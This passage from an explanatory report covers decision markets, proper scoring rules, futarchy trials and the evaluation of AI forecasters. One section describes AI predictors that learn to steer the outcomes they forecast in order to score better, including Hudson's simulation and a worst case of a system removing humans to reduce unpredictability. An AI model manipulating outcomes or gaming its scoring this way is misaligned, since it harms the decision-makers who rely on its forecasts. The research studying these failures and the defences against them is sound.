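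Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when there are several experts, nobody should be able to bet against the project, because that person would profit from bad advice. This rules out one of the main things traders do in an ordinary market. When Chen and colleagues wrote in 2014, it was still an open problem how to divide credit among experts who each know something different.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

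Even a forecast that isn't tied to a decision can influence events. For example, predictions of inflation affect what people buy, which in turn affects inflation, and predictions of crime affect where police go. Researchers call this performative prediction. A forecaster can therefore sometimes score better by making events easier to predict than by studying them.

Suppose a trusted forecaster publishes the chance that a bank will fail, and customers withdraw more money when the forecast is higher. The bank's true chance of failing is 10% plus 0.8 times the forecast. The only accurate forecast is 50%, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If she forecasts 100%, the true chance rises to 90%, and her expected penalty is only 0.10. Forecasting 0% gives the same penalty, because the true chance falls to 10%. She therefore does best by forecasting either 0% or 100%, knowing that she is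 10 percentage points off. Her expected penalty gives her no reason to prefer 0%, even though forecasting 100% makes the bank much more likely to fail.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), by Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson, examines this problem in general. According to Hudson, it shows that proper scoring rules reward forecasters for pushing outcomes towards extremes, and that the highest-scoring forecast is usually one the forecaster would no longer believe once it was public.

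This matters for AI because developers may train systems to predict accurately and then let people act on the predictions. Some researchers have proposed keeping very capable AI systems safe by having them only answer questions, not pursue goals. But a system that compares answers by their expected score could learn to choose answers that influence events in ways that raise its score. Hudson notes that this could happen even if nobody trains the system to do it. For example, companies might keep the models with the best accuracy records, including those that got them by influencing events. A model trained only on historical data might also behave differently once it can affect the outcomes. In the worst case, a powerful system could remove humans because they are a source of unpredictability.

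If the forecast affects the outcome only by changing what people do, asking for a separate forecast for each possible response removes that effect. In the bank example, the forecaster could predict what will happen if the authorities guarantee deposits and what will happen if they don't. But she could then lie in her forecast for one response to steer the authorities towards the other, which is the same problem as Othman and Sandholm's.

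### Setting two predictors against each other

Hudson's solution is to hire at least two predictors and pay each one the difference between her score and the average score of the others. The payments add up to zero. Moving the decision-maker to a more predictable action raises every predictor's score by the same amount, so the differences don't change and no predictor profits.

Suppose Othman and Sandholm's example has two predictors, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If both are honest, both earn zero. If one claims 20% for the better action, the decision-maker still believes the other's 50% and takes that action. The liar scores −0.916 against her rival's −0.693, so she loses 0.223. If both claim 20%, the decision-maker takes the worse action and both earn zero, but either could have gained 0.223 by telling the truth.

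Hudson proves that zero-sum scoring works when two or more predictors all know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action without randomizing, and every predictor is honest about that action. Hudson also proves a converse, that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this must be zero-sum. Developers therefore shouldn't expect AI systems trained some other way to give honest conditional forecasts by accident.

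A decision-maker who believes the more favourable forecast ignores half of the advice when the predictors disagree. With two predictors, a decision-maker who maximises expected value can average the forecasts instead, and the theorem still holds. Under either rule, predictors have only a weak reason to be honest about actions that nobody takes. They have some reason to avoid wild claims about such an action, because a rival could profit by getting the decision-maker to take it, which would expose the error.

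The assumption of shared knowledge is more troubling, because the guarantee of honesty depends on it and the contest rewards advisers for learning more than their rivals. Suppose two advisers agree on everything in the reporting example except the risk of an incident under the voluntary option. One thinks it is 9%, while the other has better information and knows that it is 6%. If both are honest, the government chooses the law, on which they agree, so both earn zero. But the better-informed adviser can say 4.7%, which makes the voluntary option look slightly better than the law. If the government believes the more favourable forecast, it will choose the voluntary option. She can then expect to win under the Brier score, because her forecast is 1.3 points from the true risk and her rival's is 3 points from it.

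Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker chose actions using the models' forecasts. Hudson let the training process adjust each model for its influence on the choice. These models became good at predicting the outcome of whichever action the decision-maker took, but after early progress their forecasts across all actions became much less accurate, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, the forecasts became more accurate and the results kept improving.

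In a second test, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a model removed the manipulation faster and more completely than removing the incentive did. The two versions disagreed because the training randomly switched off parts of the network, so the method worked despite some differences in what they knew. But the simulated decision-maker chose partly at random, which is not the setting of the main theorem. Hudson also built the incentive to manipulate into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how often AI forecasters would learn to manipulate in ordinary training.

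### Forecasting a signal instead of the outcome

Advisers have no reason to steer a decision if their pay doesn't depend on its outcome. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest paying them to predict evidence that the decision-maker already holds but hasn't revealed. She scores their forecasts against the evidence, infers from the forecasts what the advisers believe about each option, and chooses the option that looks best.

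In their simulations, the evidence is a signal that is favourable two-thirds of the time if an option is good and one-third of the time if it is bad. An adviser who thinks the option has a 70% chance of being good should forecast a favourable signal with probability 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3, or about 57%. The decision-maker can reverse the calculation to recover the 70%. In the simulations, software agents that learned by trial and error did about as well as a statistical model with all of their information.

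A decision-maker with no evidence of her own could give one adviser a share of the profits in return for a signal, then have the others predict it. She could also obtain the signal through peer prediction, without waiting for any outcome. All versions assume that the pieces of evidence are independent given the truth about an option, and that the people providing the signal don't collude with those predicting it. If the secret evidence is misleading and the advisers can guess how, they will be paid for predicting the mistake.

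### Advisers who care about the choice itself

So far the advisers have cared only about their scores, but many real advisers also want a particular decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a local weather forecaster who is related to the owner of a banquet hall. The mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park, but will rent the hall instead if the chance of rain is too high.

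Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 40% or more, and the forecaster believes the chance is 30% but values the booking at $50. If he loses $100 times the Brier penalty, raising his forecast to 40% costs him $1 on average and wins him the $50 booking, so he lies. Boutilier's solution is to cancel out his interest with a compensation payment. Here the mayor could pay him an extra $50 whenever she chooses the park, so that he is equally happy with either venue and only the accuracy of his forecast matters to him.

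The mayor has to know how much the adviser values the booking. If it is worth $54 to him, $4 more than she thinks, he still gains $4 by getting the hall chosen, and he will exaggerate whenever he believes the chance of rain is between 20% and 40%. If she is wrong by only $1, he will exaggerate only between 30% and 40%. Boutilier derives general limits on how much an expert will lie and how much harm the lies can do. The model assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, which is true of rain but not of most policies.

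Lovén and Tarkoma's *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) examines what a decision-maker can do when compensation is impossible. In its model, an agent reports its chance of succeeding at a task, is scored for accuracy, and also benefits if the decision-maker lets it go ahead. The approval rule that would serve the decision-maker best always gives some agents a reason to exaggerate, but she can allow for this by requiring a higher reported chance of success before approving.

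For example, suppose a decision maker should approve a task if its chance of success is at least 60%, and approval is worth 0.04 Brier points to the agent. If she approves reports of 80% or more, an agent that believes 65% will claim 80%, because the lie lowers its expected score by only 0.15², or about 0.02. An agent that believes 55% won't, because the lie would lower its expected score by 0.25², or about 0.06. The cutoff is a belief of exactly 60%, so she approves the right tasks even though many of the reports are false. To set the threshold, she has to know how much the agent values approval. If approval is worth more than 0.16 points, even an agent that believes slightly less than 60% will claim 100%, and no approval threshold can separate the good tasks from the bad.

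Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem when an agent benefits from the decision itself. As Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, a decision-maker can rescale the agent's score but not that benefit.

### Which remedy could a government use?

Congress won't choose laws at random, so Chen and colleagues' method better suits an agency that makes many small decisions. For instance, an agency that decides each month which developers to inspect could give each possible choice at least a 5% chance. It would then have to multiply payments by at most 20, and a bad choice would do little damage.

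For a single law, the government could have two advisers compete. That requires no lottery, and the advisers don't need to know what the government values. To keep their knowledge as equal as possible, the government could give both the same evidence and make them share anything they find, but having to share would give them less reason to look for more. Two equally honest advisers would also earn nothing on average from the contest, so the government would have to pay them a flat fee. It would have to treat the 6% and 7% forecasts for the rejected options with caution, since nobody would ever score them, and wait until 2031 for the score on the option it chose.

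Proxy forecasting would be quicker. The agency could commission a confidential review of what California's transparency law has uncovered, ask advisers to predict the findings, and pay them as soon as the review was finished, before Congress voted. But the agency would still have to judge how far California's experience applies to a federal law, and scoring the advisers' predictions would not test that judgement.

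Selling shares in the country's score would suit a government that wanted a recommendation more than a set of probabilities. The government has already done the hardest part, which is saying how it values incidents and the AI lead. The main difficulty is that its advisers' other interests may be much larger than any payment it could offer. If a developer expected the law to cost it $50 million, Boutilier's method would require the government to pay the company $50 million when the law passed. No government would do that, so the government would do better to exclude such companies from the scored panel and treat what they say as lobbying.

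Outside interests like these are probably a bigger danger than the score itself for most human advisers. The adviser in the reporting example gained only 0.025 points by lying, and few people would risk their reputation for that. AI forecasters may be different, because training over thousands of decisions can reinforce even a small advantage. The designers of new markets haven't solved the problem. Brown and McCormick spent months on a system for group reasoning and decisions, and in *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) they still describe using prediction markets to make real decisions as a hard problem.

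## What happened where these methods were used for real decisions?

A few companies and online organisations have used markets to decide whether to drop products, award grants or approve spending. These decisions were far smaller than the decision to pass a national reporting law, and the results that were measured came within about three months.

### Ford's car features

Ford wanted to know which new features its customers would like. Focus groups are expensive and too small to be very reliable, so Ford also asked employees in marketing, engineering and vehicle design to bet on what the groups would say. Each contract paid out if a feature, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, reached a set level of interest at a given price.

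In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) compared the prices with the results. Contracts priced below 70% of their full value paid out much less often than their prices implied. Features with mixed support among employees apparently never reached the required level of interest. Prices for the most popular features were more accurate.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz first suspected that the trading software caused the pattern, because it started every contract at 50% and prices might have stayed near there if few people traded. But the pattern was much the same when they excluded the first 25, 50 or 100 trades in each contract. Employees may have been too optimistic about Ford's ideas, or they may have preferred buying to selling. The data can't separate these explanations, because anyone optimistic about a feature had to buy. The abstract of the version that Cowgill and Zitzewitz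 published in 2015 mentions an optimism bias only at Google, which they also studied.

Inexperience may also have contributed. The records cover only 15 days, and Ford's traders made about ten trades each. Traders at Koch Industries, a materials company whose markets ran for almost five years, averaged 220 trades each. Koch's prices were accurate from the start.

Decision selection bias can't explain Ford's prices, though it seemed a possible cause in the dispute over the bronze bull. Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group and never refunded a bet, so its markets were not really conditional.

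Ford acted on the prices despite their poor calibration. It dropped the vacuum cleaner after lukewarm trading and a Ford-branded bike carrier after extremely low trading, according to InternetNews' *Ford taps cloud based prediction market*. Both decisions look reasonable, because features with weak support did even worse in focus groups than their prices implied. But focus groups are only a proxy for sales, and nobody knows whether customers would have bought either product.

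After two weeks, Ford changed the rules so that contracts paid out according to the final market price, which made them self-resolving. Cowgill and Zitzewitz couldn't obtain the focus-group results for that period, so they couldn't check whether the prices improved.

Ordinary forecasts worked better. Ford's markets on weekly car sales had a 25% lower mean squared error than its experts' forecasts, although the difference could be luck because the data covered only six models and 13 weeks (p = 0.104). At Google, employees bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, as the traders had expected. A manager told staff that, after looking into the problem, Google had changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted. It made the hire that quarter. The traders hadn't compared any options,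 but their pessimism had drawn attention to the failing plan.

### Optimism's grants contest

The closest thing to a public test of futarchy took place in 2025 at Optimism, which governs a family of blockchain networks called the Superchain. Optimism wanted to fund projects that would attract deposits to those networks. Traders and Optimism's usual Grants Council each chose five projects from the same 22, and each chosen project would receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens.

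The traders used play money to estimate how much each project's deposits would grow over 84 days if it received a grant. After Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots, 430 people took part and made 5,898 trades. These were the two sets of choices:

| Rank | Traders' choice | Forecast growth | Council's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rocket Pool | $59 million | Extra Finance |
| 2 | SuperForm | $48 million | Rocket Pool |
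| 3 | Balancer & Beets | $47 million | SuperForm |
| 4 | Avantis | $44 million | Gyroscope |
| 5 | Polynomial | $41.2 million | Reservoir |

Deposits in the traders' five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's five, according to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which had missed the council's top five by one point. The traders picked the two best performers, but also the worst performer on either list.

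The traders and the council each picked only three projects that the other did not. Even if all three of the traders' own picks had outgrown all three of the council's, it would have proved little, because luck alone would produce that result one time in 20.

The traders were much worse at predicting amounts. They expected their five projects to gain $239 million in total, but a commenter on Optimism's report put the real gain at about $31 million. Optimism suggests that traders forecast too high because they were using play money and had nothing to lose, and that some may have wanted to help particular projects win. Inflated forecasts may still rank projects correctly, but a funder can't use them to judge whether a grant is worth its cost.

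Rocket Pool, the traders' favourite, gained nothing. The problem was that the question didn't fit the project. Rocket Pool was trying to get people to deposit its token across the Superchain, but the contest counted only deposits in Rocket Pool itself. The council had also ranked it highly, in second place, so better forecasters might not have helped.

The council's side responded that the council was a poor comparison group, because its members had received little more than project names on a spreadsheet and some had left votes blank. They suggested comparing the traders with a random selection instead. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process, which would have given it more information.

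The question also had a more fundamental flaw, because it left out how much each project would grow without a grant. A project that would reach $41 million with a grant and $40 million without one would rank above a project that the grant would raise from zero to $30 million.

Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later tested whether the grants themselves had an effect. It compared projects just above and below the cutoff, whose forecasts were almost identical. Funded projects seemed to grow more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for each project's earlier growth. With only five funded projects and 17 unfunded ones, the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

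### A contest with real money

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a large cryptocurrency exchange, tried a similar contest with real money in July 2025. Traders had four days to predict which of four lending services would attract the most deposits to Unichain, Uniswap's blockchain, over the next month. The service with the highest forecast would receive $100,000 (Geer, 2025, *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*). *Winner of Unichain growth CFM 1* (2025) reports that Morpho had the highest forecast.

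Walsh (2025), in *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update*, reports $70,000 of trading and deposits at Morpho averaging $207 million over 30 days. Walsh gives no figures for the three losers, so readers can't tell whether the traders chose well. The foundation committed a separate $250,000 to encourage lending through Morpho on the same blockchain, which may account for some of the deposits. It committed another $250,000 to the company that ran the markets, more than twice the grant that the traders were allocating.

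### Organisations run by token price

Some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are blockchain-based, routinely use market prices to make decisions. DAO members usually govern a shared fund by voting with digital tokens. MetaDAO instead approves proposals that traders expect to raise the price of the organisation's token. Helius' *Futarchy and Governance* calls MetaDAO the first application of futarchy in practice.

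In October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, an average of $2.3 million each, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. Galaxy is a digital-asset investment firm, so it has an interest in the sector's growth. Its total measures only the money the markets control, not trading volume or the quality of the decisions.

In *Futarchy in decentralized science*, Weidener and Shilina report that futarchy would have led to the same decisions as the past votes they examined at VitaDAO, which funds biomedical research. But they estimated the results of passing and rejecting each proposal themselves rather than running markets, and they already knew how members had voted.

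A token price can help judge long-run strategy because it can move as soon as traders change their minds about an organisation's distant future. Nobody has to wait ten years for a result. But the price also rises and falls with the whole cryptocurrency market, so a trader can judge a proposal correctly and still lose money. It also measures only what the token's owners stand to gain, which makes it a poor model for a government.

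### How a worthless proposal can pass

A proposer may be able to buy approval for a payment if they would gain more from it than the token's owners would lose by trading against it. In *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, for example, someone asks an organisation to pay their consulting company $1 million for work the organisation doesn't need. The token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and 98 cents if it passes. The organisation approves a proposal only if its "pass" price is at least 2% above its "fail" price.

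The proposer therefore has to hold the "pass" price at $1.02 by buying every token that others offer at that price. Each one costs 4 cents more than it is worth. If others sell 10 million tokens, the proposer loses $400,000 on them but collects $1 million. The scheme is profitable unless they sell at least 25 million. If the proposal fails anyway, the trades are undone and the proposer loses little more than the cost of submitting it.

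Many owners would rather keep a slightly damaged investment than sell a 98-cent token for $1.02 in the "pass" market, because selling there means giving up their stake if the proposal passes. Letting outsiders bet against the proposal would help, but the proposer can discourage them by hiding the details. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the hidden terms are bad. Selling a million tokens would earn her $26,000 if she is right but cost her $60,000 if the terms are excellent. On average she would lose $8,400, so she stays out.

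A proposer can also lower the "fail" price. In another example, a company that provides trading services asks for a $500,000 renewal grant for work worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its services if refused. The threat lowers the "fail" price to 96.5 cents. The grant would reduce the token's value to 99 cents, but that is still more than 2% above the "fail" price, so the proposal clears the 2% hurdle without any manipulation of the "pass" price.

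Decision selection bias creates a third opportunity, as one of Hanson's readers had feared. Suppose a $600,000 marketing campaign has a 20% chance of including a valuable partnership. The campaign would be worth $1.2 million with the partnership and $100,000 without it, so it would lose $280,000 on average. If news about the partnership will arrive before trading closes, the campaign's "pass" price can be too high for the same reason as coin B's in the two-coin market. The real effect would be weaker than these figures suggest, because some campaigns without the partnership would also pass.

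The post recommends having reviewers reject vague or threatening proposals before trading starts, and enforcing proposers' promises afterwards. But reviewers could block their rivals' proposals and approve harmful ones of their own. An organisation that adopted futarchy to avoid trusting a few insiders would then have to trust a few insiders again.

All these examples are hypothetical. A reader replied that they would seldom work in practice, because people who saw an organisation approve one such payment would expect more to follow. The reader would value the token 5% to 10% lower, not 1% or 2%. In the consulting example, with 10 million tokens sold, the proposer would still gain $300,000 after a 5% drop but would lose $200,000 after a 10% drop. The counterargument is that the same rule applies to each proposal separately, so approving one bad payment needn't make the next more likely.

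### A test on 817 markets

That disagreement is partly about how strongly other traders trade against someone who moves a price. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on Manifold in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). They randomly divided 817 yes-or-no markets into three groups, then bet enough to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one group and lower it by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. They recorded the prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

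Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders and more activity were harder to manipulate, as were markets whose questions also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could find a second estimate. A follow-up experiment in markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

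Moving the prices also cost very little. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where a 5-point shift would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, about $2 at the time. The average market had 27 traders when the researchers placed their bets.

Their simulations suggest why prices don't fully recover. With 11 traders with a wide range of views, the price returns only about 40% of the way, because each trader limits how much money they will risk to correct it. Recovery is weaker if traders treat the price itself as evidence, since they then partly believe the manipulated price. A 5-point change may be small enough to look plausible, while a much larger one might attract more bets against it.

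Half of a 5-point push would be enough to reverse the order of the law and the voluntary option in the reporting example.

The experiment is a weaker test of Hanson's claim that manipulators attract people who profit by betting against them, because nobody had an obvious motive to push these prices and no decision depended on them. A market on an important law would attract more manipulators, but also more people looking for pricing mistakes. Laboratory results are mixed. Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that manipulation did not make prices less accurate in one experiment by Hanson and two colleagues, but that in another its effect depended on how closely traders' information was related.

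### From quarterly results to long-run strategy

Ford and Optimism both replaced the outcome they wanted with one they could measure sooner, and neither tested how well the substitute predicted the original. Ford cared about long-term sales but measured focus-group interest. Optimism measured deposits over 84 days, partly because its governance season was ending, but deposits can be withdrawn soon after they arrive. Optimism now recommends longer evaluation periods.

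We can learn more about long-run strategy from the failures in these cases than from the successes. A question that misled traders over 84 days would probably mislead them over ten years too, and a market whose price costs $2 to move is no safer when its outcome is years away. The successes depended partly on quick feedback. In Google's markets and Ford's sales markets, biases faded as traders gained experience and the less skilled ones left. Traders who wait decades for a result can't learn this way unless they also practise on questions that resolve sooner.

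### Why so few organisations use them

Very little of the trading on Kalshi and Polymarket concerns policy or strategy, although the two now handle billions of dollars of it a month and supporters of prediction markets have long hoped that more traders and more money would make the markets useful. An analysis published by Asterisk (2026) found that about 90% of Kalshi's trading is on sports and over 80% of Polymarket's is on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. Of about 194,000 markets, mostly from 2024 onwards, it classed 6,797 as potentially useful.

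Even these markets have not become more accurate since early 2025, and the median amount of trading in them has fallen. More trading was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. That is mildly encouraging for longer-range questions, although 90 days is still short for a strategy.

Few institutions seem to want the forecasts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Kalshi ran weekly markets on cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended. They attracted an average of only $8,000 each, and Asterisk found no sign that hospitals or disease agencies used them. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than a decade, with little effect on institutions. It also tried conditional questions about policies, but the people they were meant to inform did not use them. The analyst who reported these findings was formerly Metaculus's chief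 technology officer and now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so they have inside knowledge but also a reason to emphasise the failings of the alternatives.

Decision markets have more trouble finding traders than election markets do, because few people know much about one company's options. The need for secrecy reduces the number further, and it is often greatest for an organisation's most important strategic choices. Google let all its employees trade, so it had to leave out some confidential projects. Ford and Koch restricted trading to selected staff, which protects secrets but leaves fewer people to correct a bad price.

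In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked trader on Manifold, argues that forecasting has had long enough to prove itself. Abramovitch estimates that the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, has spent nearly $100 million on it. Abramovitch can point to lives that malaria charities saved and hens that animal campaigns freed from cages, but not to important decisions that forecasts demonstrably improved. Abramovitch adds that if forecasts were so useful, funders would pay for answers to important questions, not for more platforms and tools.

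The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive disagreed in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, writing that the Institute has influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. One public example is its 2022 tournament, whose participants expected AI to master most existing tests within a few years. This forecast partly inspired a large funder to pay for better tests.

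The example shows that forecasts can influence a funding decision, but not that they improved it. Another commenter made this objection to the Institute's evidence in general. Confidentiality is a legitimate reason for withholding details, and the Institute says it has shared case studies with its funders, but outsiders can't check them. The chief executive also thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks, whose influence is just as hard to measure. The comparison is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of the benefits, which Abramovitch complained nobody has shown.

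The two sides agree on more than the title of Abramovitch's post suggests. The chief executive accepts that the work has fallen far short of early hopes and that forecasters still struggle to ask the conditional questions decision-makers need answered. In the chief executive's experience, forecasts of a policy's effects are often the most helpful, but prediction markets are bad at producing them.

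Better questions might still go unused. The founder of a firm that has supplied forecasting software to more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks said in the same debate that customers cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Acting on a forecast could mean admitting a mistake or giving up some control. A software seller has a reason to blame the customers, but the explanation fits Asterisk's finding that accurate forecasts often have no institutional users.

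The founder suggests that leaders agree in advance on how a forecast will change a decision. In the reporting example, a government could promise to review a voluntary scheme if the forecast chance of full disclosure fell below 30%. This would make the forecast harder to ignore, but would also give developers and campaigners a reason to manipulate it.

A randomised trial could give forecasts to some decision-makers and not others to test whether the forecasts improve decisions. One participant in the debate, who works on a platform for predicting social-science results, didn't know of any completed trials but was working on one.

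## How can an AI system's strategic advice be scored through its forecasts?

Hiring a team of superforecasters to study one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). The AI agents tested in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) researched a question and gave a probability in about six minutes, for 14 to 55 cents. A government could therefore require an AI adviser to supply hundreds of forecasts with every recommendation, then score the ones that resolve. This would help only if AI systems can forecast the kinds of events that strategy depends on, and if a good forecasting record is a reason to trust the rest of their advice.

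### How accurate AI forecasters are

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the institute published in July 2026, reports that the scores of several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best-scoring system, from the company Cassi AI, writes subquestions, searches for news and combines several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which often concern one-off events.

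But the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, and the newest AI systems answered different questions. The Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but accepts that the comparison grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, complains that continuously improving AI systems are being compared with two-year-old human results. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

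Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. A gap that small could easily be luck (p = 0.935). But four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a buyer would need to choose an AI forecaster carefully.

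AI systems also do well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was leading the summer cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

Prediction markets are harder for AI models to match. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, recorded what four search services returned for 150 open market questions in September 2026. They later gave this evidence to AI models, hiding anything that showed the market's price. The market's Brier score just before the events was 0.176 (lower is better), while four models scored between 0.217 and 0.244. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the questions had resolved, scored 0.208. The models almost matched the market on standard sports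 bets, and nearly all of the gap came from other subjects, such as album sales and awards.

Models seem to trail the market in large part because they fail to find information. Tao and colleagues had an AI judge examine the cases where models trailed the market most, and it attributed nearly three times as much of the gap in scores to missing public information as to misreading. Changing the search service moved one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst of the four models. The test didn't include the strongest models available, so it doesn't show how far the best systems trail a market.

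An earlier project, Prophet Arena, gave models the same news and the current market prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used it to test models on 1,367 events and found promising returns from betting on the models' forecasts. But as an event approached, the models took in new information more slowly than markets.

### Conditional questions are a different test

Almost all of these results concern ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election. A government choosing a reporting law needs answers to conditional questions about what will happen under each option. According to Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed partly to misunderstand the conditional questions.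 The experts thought AI had since improved but was still worse at such questions than top superforecasters, and they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. They expected results from a better test within a few months.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a policy causes, because a government's choice can be evidence about conditions that also affect the outcome. Forecasting separately for every combination of confounders would be too much work for a panel of people, but an AI system could do it easily. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, though there are no studies of how well it works.

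Nobody can rerun history to score a causal forecast, so the Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to measure its effect. They can see how much worse AI systems are at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones. A game is simpler than politics, so the results will help with real policies only if the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of forecast is similar in both settings.

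### Leaked answers, copied prices and lucky guesses

The quickest way to test a model's forecasting is to ask it about past events whose outcomes are supposedly unavailable to it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak. Suppose a researcher in 2025 gives a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If the model has evidence that the researcher already has the answer, it can infer "no" without forecasting anything, because "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be inferred from their timing.

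Search engines leak answers too. A search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned results about American politics, though the date became politically famous only in 2021. Websites also update old pages without changing the date. Tao and colleagues measured this leakage by repeating searches after 60 of their questions had settled, with filters meant to remove later pages. One service's results almost directly revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. A Gemini model using those results had a Brier score of 0.080, compared with 0.224 when it used results that another service had returned before the events.

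Liptay and colleagues reduced this problem by saving about 10,000 web pages for each of 1,417 questions from October 2025. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, seemed to use information that was not available in October. An agency that tested an AI adviser on past laws would face the same problem, because the adviser might already have information about how those laws turned out.

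A forecaster can also look skilled by copying other people. ForecastBench shows participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that someone who submitted this price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Those models lacked the tools of the best systems, but the difference shows how much a price can help.

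Dominus found that, of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both had seen the prices, so that access doesn't undermine the finding that they are about equal. But an AI system advising on a new law would usually have no market price to copy, so its accuracy without one matters more. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a system adds to the human forecast. A system scored this way can safely see that forecast.

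The number of questions can be misleading too, because one event may decide many of them. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system in September 2024 answering questions about American policy in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. In an extreme case, 100 questions might depend entirely on an election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% every time and scores 0.25. Another assumes a Republican victory and answers every question with certainty, so it scores 0 if the Republicans win and 1 if they lose. Its average score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but it has an even chance of ranking first. If a third forecaster assumes a Democratic victory and answers with the same certainty, one of the two overconfident forecasters is sure to rank first.

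The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. It isn't clear whether AI forecasters do the same, but companies that keep whichever system scores best will tend to select ones that took risks and got lucky. In the reporting example, forecasts about disclosure, incidents and the country's lead may all depend on how fast AI advances, so an adviser that guessed the speed correctly could look knowledgeable about all three. Testing systems over several periods, each with different major events, reduces the effect of one lucky guess on their scores.

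### Checking forecasts against each other

A scorer can find some mistakes before any question resolves. The chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B)

Suppose an AI adviser gives the reporting law a 40% chance of passing and full disclosure an 80% chance if it passes. The chance of both must then be 32%. If the adviser says 20% when asked directly for the chance of both, at least one of its three answers is wrong.

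A bettor could exploit the contradiction if the adviser were willing to trade at those probabilities. She would buy a contract on both events for 20 cents. She would also sell a called-off contract on disclosure for 80 cents, to be refunded if the law doesn't pass, and sell four-fifths of a 40-cent contract on the law. These are her gains and losses in cents:

| | Law and full disclosure | Law without full disclosure | No law |
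|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "law and disclosure" | +80 | −20 | −20 |
| Sell "disclosure if law" | −20 | +80 | 0 |
| Sell 0.8 of "law" | −48 | −48 | +32 |
| Total | +12 | +12 | +12 |

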